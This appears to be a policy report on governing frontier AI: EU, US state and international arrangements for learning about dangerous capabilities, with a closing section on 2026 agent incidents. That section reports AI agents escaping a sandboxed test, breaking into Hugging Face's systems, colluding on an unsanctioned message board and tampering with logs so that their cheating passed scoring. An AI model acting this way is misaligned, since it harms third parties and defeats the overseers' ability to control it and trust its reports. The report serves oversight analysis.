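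Among other examples, Bello cites the more than 700 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model that OpenAI published on 6 October. Mathematicians could check the proofs, given enough time, but they could not examine the model that wrote them. She wants the EU and Canada to use their summit in Montreal to jointly demand a view of such models.

The European Commission states that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should know that some unreleased models exist. But under the Code, a model's risk report is due only before release. A developer with no plans to sell a model in Europe may also argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

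Virkkunen's argument is reasonable for models that developers intend to sell in Europe. Bello has the better argument on automated AI research, because a developer could use a model internally for months and sell only its successors. The Commission could narrow this gap by treating internal use as part of developing the models that are sold, and asking about it under Article 91. Canada has no comparable law to interpret this way. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said the country's voluntary code carries little weight because major frontier developers have not signed it.

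### How rare such powers are

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that they call AI middle powers, meaning that no developer headquartered there has trained a frontier model. The twenty include the EU and the United Kingdom, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

Five researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or that addressed risks specific to such models, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. They then extracted the provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and reporting serious incidents.

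The researchers normally made one record for each section of a document. For each prohibition, they noted whether it concerned a system's capabilities, its use or the resulting harm, and whether the text named a way to detect a breach. If a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded a confirmed absence to distinguish countries without a rule from countries nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

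Of the 127 prohibitions in the database, 90 concern uses, 24 concern capabilities and 13 concern outcomes. In 56% of them, the text does not specify who would notice a breach. Most of the rest leave the regulated party to monitor itself or do not name a monitor, and only 14% of the rest, about eight prohibitions, identify somebody else. Absolute bans do particularly badly, with 27 of 39 naming no means of detection.

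None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. A ban on uses can work without one, because the authorities can punish misuse when they find it. But without a threshold, developers cannot test a model against a prohibition before releasing it.

Duties to test models are also weak. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The other is in South Korea's AI law, although the paper's abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

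Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU leads partly because they drew some of their categories from the AI Act. They also counted provisions without measuring their strength, left out defence and national security, and studied what the texts require rather than what officials do. Even so, the difference between bodies that can only test and one that can also act does not depend on how they counted. The EU also shares the gap in detection, since none of its prohibitions names the AI Office as the body that must watch for breaches.

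Schwab and colleagues describe two views on whether European rules will also help the other middle powers. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to Europeans, so other countries gain little. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a different version for each market would be expensive, so customers everywhere would get the safer one. Even if the second view is right, a regulator in Kenya or Brazil would not learn what the tests found, because the developer sends its report to the AI Office.

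## California, New York and Illinois: reporting and audit laws

Three US states have passed laws that make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and follow them. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, Illinois will also make large developers hire an independent auditor every year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first, and the other two laws copy many of its definitions almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Technology companies had pressed for changes, and the version she approved was weaker than the legislature's and closer to California's, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. She signed the final amendments in March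 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Illinois's law, SB 315, includes both reporting and audit requirements. The bill had Republican and Democratic sponsors and passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

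### What a developer has to do

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and count the computation used for later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. The laws let the company choose its thresholds, but it can be fined for not following its published framework, which used to be a voluntary commitment. The company can still change the framework, as Anthropic did with its biological threshold in May 2026, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

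The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model helps cause by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

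The table draws on California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
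| Revenue of a large developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
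| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

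The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police.

These penalties are small for large developers. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would damage a company's reputation, but a developer that expects to earn tens of millions of dollars by ignoring its framework has little financial reason to follow it. Smaller companies that train models above the computation threshold must also report incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers.

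### A model crosses a biological threshold

Suppose a large developer has offices in all three states, and its staff are using an unreleased model. On 1 April 2028, the day after the company submitted its quarterly summaries, its testers conclude that the model meets the company's own threshold for help with biological weapons. Nobody has been hurt, and nobody has stolen the model's weights.

The developer doesn't have to tell any of the three governments that day. The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

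- Someone gains access to the weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

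Crossing a capability threshold is not a reportable incident. Even if someone then stole the model's weights, the developer would not have to file an incident report until the theft had led to harm.

The authorities would probably first hear about the model in the next quarterly summary, around 1 July, and they might not learn much from it. The summary has to cover any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use". The company could reasonably conclude that its own staff are unlikely to make a pathogen, and report a low risk without explaining what the model could help an outsider do. The public would not see the summary, because all three laws exempt it from public records requests.

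New York's RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer that kept a model in its Californian offices would have nothing to report to New York.

An employee could alert the authorities sooner. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or a violation of the law. If a developer's framework required stronger security for a model and managers ignored that requirement, an employee could report a violation to the attorney general. A violation would be harder to show if the company had followed a weak framework.

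The Illinois audit might not cover the event until up to a year later. The auditor would see unredacted versions of the company's published documents and check whether the company had followed the law and its own framework. But the auditor has no duty to retest the model or to judge whether the company chose a sensible threshold. The company then has 30 days to publish the report and send it to the authorities, with redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

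These laws do not allow officials in any of the three states to order a developer to stop training or using a model. An attorney general can sue for a penalty if a developer breaks its framework. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to develop or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, not the model's capabilities. The penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day.

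Officials could still warn an authority with stronger powers, such as the federal department that suspended Fable 5. New York's law expressly lets them pass on the summaries of internal risk. The corresponding provision in Illinois covers only incident reports, and California's covers incident and whistleblower reports.

If the model had also deceived its developer to escape monitoring during ordinary use, and this had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and to California within 15 days of discovering it. The laws therefore require developers to report some dangerous behaviour much sooner than a dangerous ability.

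New York may be able to change this without a new law. Its office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to give notice within days of crossing one of their own thresholds seems to fall within that power, although a developer might challenge it in court.

### California's register of auditors

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' misleadingly titled *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

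From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone in California from selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law unless they have registered with the Government Operations Agency. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to bias them. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

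SB 813 creates a higher tier that auditors can choose to apply for. The agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The law does not require developers to hire one or to undergo an audit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers' incentive is legal protection, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An analysis by the California State Assembly reports that technology trade associations opposed even this voluntary arrangement, while AI safety groups supported it.

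California will keep a register of auditors but will not require developers to use them. Illinois will require audits without keeping a register, though it does set some conditions. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, so the conflicts of interest that Stein and colleagues described are still possible.

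Newsom may want to go further. On 18 September he brought forward some of the deadlines and asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on several stronger measures. These included stationing verification organisations inside frontier companies, having them check safety frameworks and risk assessments, and a government-verified "kill switch". Another measure would expand incident reporting to cover loss of control, which SB 53 now counts as an incident in its own right only when it causes death or injury. That change would probably require a new law, because SB 53 itself defines the incidents. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so much of this will depend on his successor.

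### Should US states be doing this?

Supporters say these laws fill a federal gap. In late September 2026, Newsom said California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership" (CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*). He had also called on the federal government to pass strong national rules, so he does not see California's laws as a substitute for federal ones.

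The sponsors of the three laws do not think the laws are enough either. On 3 September, after AI agents under test had broken into other companies' systems, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, asked developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. Developers would together slow the race for more capable models until safety work had caught up, and third parties would verify the slowdown. The five sponsors expected the technology to move faster than governments could, though they did not offer the framework as a replacement for government action. The two-developer game calls for this kind of joint restraint, which none of the three laws can bring about.

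The three laws have so far created little of the patchwork that opponents of separate state laws object to, in which a developer has to follow different rules in each US state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and describes them as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their best models in all three states anyway. A company can meet all the incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 in an emergency. It still has to deal with several agencies, and the burden would grow if other states chose different definitions or thresholds.

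Another objection is that national security is a federal responsibility. An emergency office in Sacramento or Springfield lacks CAISI's access to government weapons experts. This is a good argument for federal assessment but a weaker one against states collecting reports, which officials can pass on to the people best able to interpret them. The laws also let developers remove sensitive information from published documents on national security grounds, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

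All three laws let officials designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows the designated rules then meets the corresponding state duty. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required comparable independent audits.

Congress could pre-empt these laws by passing a federal statute that overrides them, and SB 53 expressly gives way to the extent that it does. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so without an act of Congress the administration would have to persuade judges that the law conflicts with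 existing federal law or the Constitution. The White House Accord does not override any statute either. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) nevertheless describes growing tension between California's legislation and the federal preference for self-regulation.

Only California could enforce its law during 2026, since New York's and Illinois's had not taken effect. California's attorney general has to sue to recover a penalty, so a fine would normally leave a public record. The reports that developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services remain confidential, but from 1 January 2027 the office must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

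## The United Nations, the network of institutes and the US–China channel

Californian and EU laws don't cover a model that a Chinese company trains and uses only in China, nor does Chinese law cover one that a San Francisco company uses only internally. Covering both requires an arrangement between states. By December 2026 there were several: two scientific reviews, a series of United Nations meetings, a network of government testing institutes, a declaration signed in Paris, and a planned channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting incidents. Most only circulate information. Only the UN Security Council can order states to act, and it has never used that power on AI.

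| Arrangement | Getting information | Assessing | Deciding | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Existing research | Yearly report on AI in general | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | Periodic review of risks | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Statements and written submissions | No | No | No |
| UN Security Council | Invited speakers | No | Possible, but open to veto | Possible, but open to veto |
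| Network of institutes | Whatever each member can obtain | Joint tests, mainly to improve methods | No | No |
| Paris Call | Promised disclosure by developers | Promised independent tests | Developers and individual states | No |
| US–China channel | Whatever each government reports | No | Each government for itself | No |

### Two scientific reviews

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and gave it a three-year term. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair it. The panel's main task is a yearly report that brings together existing research.

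The panel presented its first yearly report in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise its findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and two of them matter for capability thresholds. First, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Second, the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. If that pace holds, this capacity will be three to eight times as great by the next report.

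The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel also has no right to test a model or demand a developer's unpublished results. It can warn governments that control methods in general are falling behind, but it cannot tell them that a particular unreleased model has crossed a threshold.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also leads, has the same limit. Britain launched it with 28 countries and the EU at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, examined how the interim edition was written. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN commented on drafts and could record their dissent, as Ireland's representative did over a tone they found "excessively negative", but the chair decided the final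 text. The writers used only published sources and had no way to use classified or proprietary data, so nobody inspected a laboratory for the report.

Pouget and colleagues wanted two reports. Independent scientists would write a fast, narrow one on advanced AI, and governments would help write a broader one at the UN, as they do for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for a government to disown, but a full cycle takes five to seven years.

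The UN panel turned out closer to the fast model. Governments do not negotiate its text, so it can report every year, but they can also more easily ignore findings they dislike.

### What the UN meetings have produced

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance together with the panel, as a place for governments to discuss the evidence. All 193 member states could attend the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and 163 sent delegations, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first.

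Tanner and colleagues also report on a private discussion that policy specialists held two weeks later. Several saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others had found the debate abstract. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that.

Tony Oweke, who helped set up both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that member states can review the bodies' mandates only in 2027 or 2028. A review could let the bodies start work on norms. Any state can propose a General Assembly resolution before then, but it would not bind a developer or its government.

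On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France called the meeting while it held the presidency. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Developers' capability thresholds describe many of the same dangers.

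The meeting was a briefing, at which members listen to speakers and state their positions. In theory the Council could go further, because the UN Charter lets it impose sanctions that every member state must apply. But the United States and China, where monitoring matters most, are permanent members, and either could veto a measure against its own developers.

A former OECD chief of staff complained in IPS Journal that the outside speakers were company executives and Bengio, with nobody from civil society or the Global South. The Council's mandate also kept AI's effects on jobs and inequality off the agenda, although many governments care about these at least as much as the topics discussed.

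In November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It ended with a call for member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, dpa-AFX reported. António Guterres, the secretary-general who issued the call, leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary for 15 December to build political support before the May session, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

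Some of the UN's more practical work happens in its telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union. Its security standards group has gone from eight projects on AI agents to 25 in a year. The group's standards could specify how an agent proves its identity, what records it leaves and how an operator suspends it. Biometric Update points out that governments still have to decide who must follow such standards, who inspects, and what happens to those who don't comply.

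### The network of institutes

Government bodies that test AI models have their own group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

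The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran their first joint test in 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The institutes have mostly learned about method, such as how much a change of language or test settings can alter a score. This helps with monitoring thresholds, because two governments that test the same model differently may disagree about whether it is dangerous.

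The institutes can share methods more easily than models, because each negotiates its own access to closed models. Tanner and colleagues record, for example, that the American institute, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Other members of the network gain no right to those models, and an institute that receives confidential information from a developer cannot freely pass it on.

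The United States and Britain both helped to found the network of institutes, but when the United States blocked British testing in autumn 2026, membership gave the British institute no right it could invoke.

Members may not want much more integration. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports closer exchanges on risk assessment but has stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

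### The Paris Call and Britain's G20 presidency

Takaichi was speaking after a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France convened on 9 November 2026, partly by video link. It brought together about fifty participants, including heads of government, the US treasury secretary and the leaders of seven AI companies, and produced the Paris Call for AI Security. The commitments, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out in most detail, fall on different groups:

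- Developers of advanced models will publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, build in ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight.
- Governments, developers and researchers will establish a common framework for evaluations, drawing on the network of institutes. Tests will concentrate on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control.
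- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

Signatories also promise earlier warnings and better reporting of serious incidents, and they will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. They will put only non-sensitive test results in a public repository. For biological weapons in particular, testers are likely to withhold the results that best show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

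If developers kept these promises, outsiders would get much of the information and assessment that the UN bodies lack. But the French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not among the first six states to sign.

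Macron told the Bridgetown summit that the total had reached 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. That would give the Call some force, since few developers would want to lose customers in several rich countries at once. But each government would have to write the condition into its own law.

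Britain wants to continue this work when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the forefront of the agenda, offer the British institute's expertise and promote international standards, Libnanews reports. He also plans to discuss benefits such as treatments for cancer and dementia. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either country could hold out for weaker language, and its declarations are not legally binding.

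### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two governments could cover more of the frontier than a declaration by dozens of other governments. The two had long agreed on little. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden declared that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but not much followed. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)).

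At their Washington summit later that month, the two presidents announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. The two governments described the arrangement in similar terms but gave it different names. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry on the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

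The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The term could matter if the two sides define what their agreement covers, because Trump's order defines "super intelligence" to include ordinary software that makes predictions.

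They have not published such a definition. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας* (2026) notes that the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents justify using it or what each side would share.

If an American company's AI agent broke into the computers of a Shanghai hospital during testing, the company would have to notice and tell the US government. American officials would then have to judge whether the break-in was serious enough to report, and reach somebody in Beijing who could tell an accident from an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require major companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated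 technical staff.

The United States is not ready for the first step, because it probably has no general federal duty to report incidents, and reports under US state laws go to state officials.

Even a simple channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

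The channel would do much less to monitor thresholds. A model that becomes able to help a beginner make a pathogen has caused no incident, so neither government would have a reason to call. All the information would also be volunteered by the government responsible for the developer. A government that had decided to cheat would not report itself, so the channel would barely raise the probability of detecting a violation.

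The dialogue could eventually go further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested a fuller agenda. The two governments would agree on how to grade risks, including which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control, and on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what follows if one side fails to report. Agreed grades would come close to a common threshold, but neither government has committed to this agenda.

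The next exchange was due in November, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Accounts of the meeting again differed. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or when officials would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

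Five days after the presidents met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the separate officials' dialogue as due that month. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why governments disagree

American officials object more to international authority over AI than to international discussion of it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The United States sent a working-level official to the Geneva Dialogue, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. In June it had gathered 34 other countries behind a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach.

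Agreeing on guardrails with Xi is compatible with this position because a bilateral deal, unlike a UN inspectorate, leaves each government in charge of its own developers. Oweke called it "an extremely uphill task" to persuade Washington to invest political capital in the UN.

China has been more willing to build international institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, not as a monitor. Tanner and colleagues think it reflects an ambition to create an alternative structure for AI governance. Two rival sets of institutions could make it harder to agree on common thresholds, since each might develop its own tests.

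Competition makes both governments wary of exposing what their developers can do. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Bessent said after the meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allowed.

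Many developing countries worry instead that they will be shut out. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation worked on the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue. She told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some governments had asked during the negotiations whether "safety" was a way to block their access to AI. They feared a repeat of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five recognised powers keep their weapons and everyone else promises not to acquire any. Dwan has since seen more agreement that governments need to discuss safety.

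These governments' support for monitoring may therefore depend on what they get in return. Inspections in California or Hangzhou pose little risk to a country without frontier developers, but it could lose a great deal if the findings were used to deny it useful models. Training its officials to evaluate AI would help both its own development and the shared monitoring effort.

### Whether shared science has to come before inspection

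One defence of these bodies is that states have to agree on the facts before they can agree on inspectors. Pouget and colleagues argue that a shared scientific understanding was necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it did not guarantee cooperation. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, wants an eventual UN convention on AI but would similarly begin with groundwork, in his case comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting, because countries do not trust one another. Even Kratsios's remark to the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand" could support more joint research.

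The argument is strong on measurement, because inspectors need a test whose result both sides accept. The two Chinese research groups disagreed about self-replication even without a national rivalry between them, and American and Chinese inspectors using different tests would have even more to argue about. The institutes can work on a shared test now, using open-weight models, without asking any government to open a laboratory.

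However, scientific assessment of this kind is slow. If agents' software capacity kept growing at the rate the UN panel reports, it would double at least eight times during a five-year cycle like the IPCC's. Yearly reports reduce the delay but cannot remove it, and the panel itself warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

Published research also leaves out much of what a monitor needs. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that private companies own the most current data on frontier capabilities and that commercial interests affect what they share. A scientific body cannot close that gap with published sources alone. It would need some access to unreleased models and internal test results, which is already part of what an inspector would ask for.

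Governments could therefore start with limited access while the science develops. For example, an agreed group of scientists could examine one unreleased model at the developer's offices and publish only whether it met a common threshold. The developer would reveal less than in a full inspection, and governments would find out whether their tests work on unreleased frontier models. Neither the UN panel nor the network of institutes has the authority to require even this limited access.

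## The agent incidents of 2026: who found out, and when

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and got into other organisations' computers without being instructed to. The known damage was limited, but the incidents are a practical test of the monitoring that existed, because some of the models involved were used only inside the company that built them. An outside body able to follow internal deployment should have learned of these cases early.

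| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When a government learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
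| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, in at least two cases | 24 July | Before 30 July | 30 July |
| Gemini test (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and went looking for material that would help them pass the test. According to a timeline by the blogger Dubach, on 11 July they entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to the same timeline.

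Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing who was behind it. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI linked its models to the breach on 20 July, when its staff followed up an alert about other suspicious activity and found login details that Hugging Face had also seen the attacker use.

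OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they found a compromised internal system and took it offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' behaviour was.

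The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that few OpenAI staff used and the company never meant to release. A government institute that tests models before release would therefore not have seen it, however good its tests were.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate afterwards. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, had used an unsanctioned message board. Some had also tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring system would accept their cheating, according to a summary by Greenblatt, one of the investigators. Any outside monitor would depend heavily on such logs.

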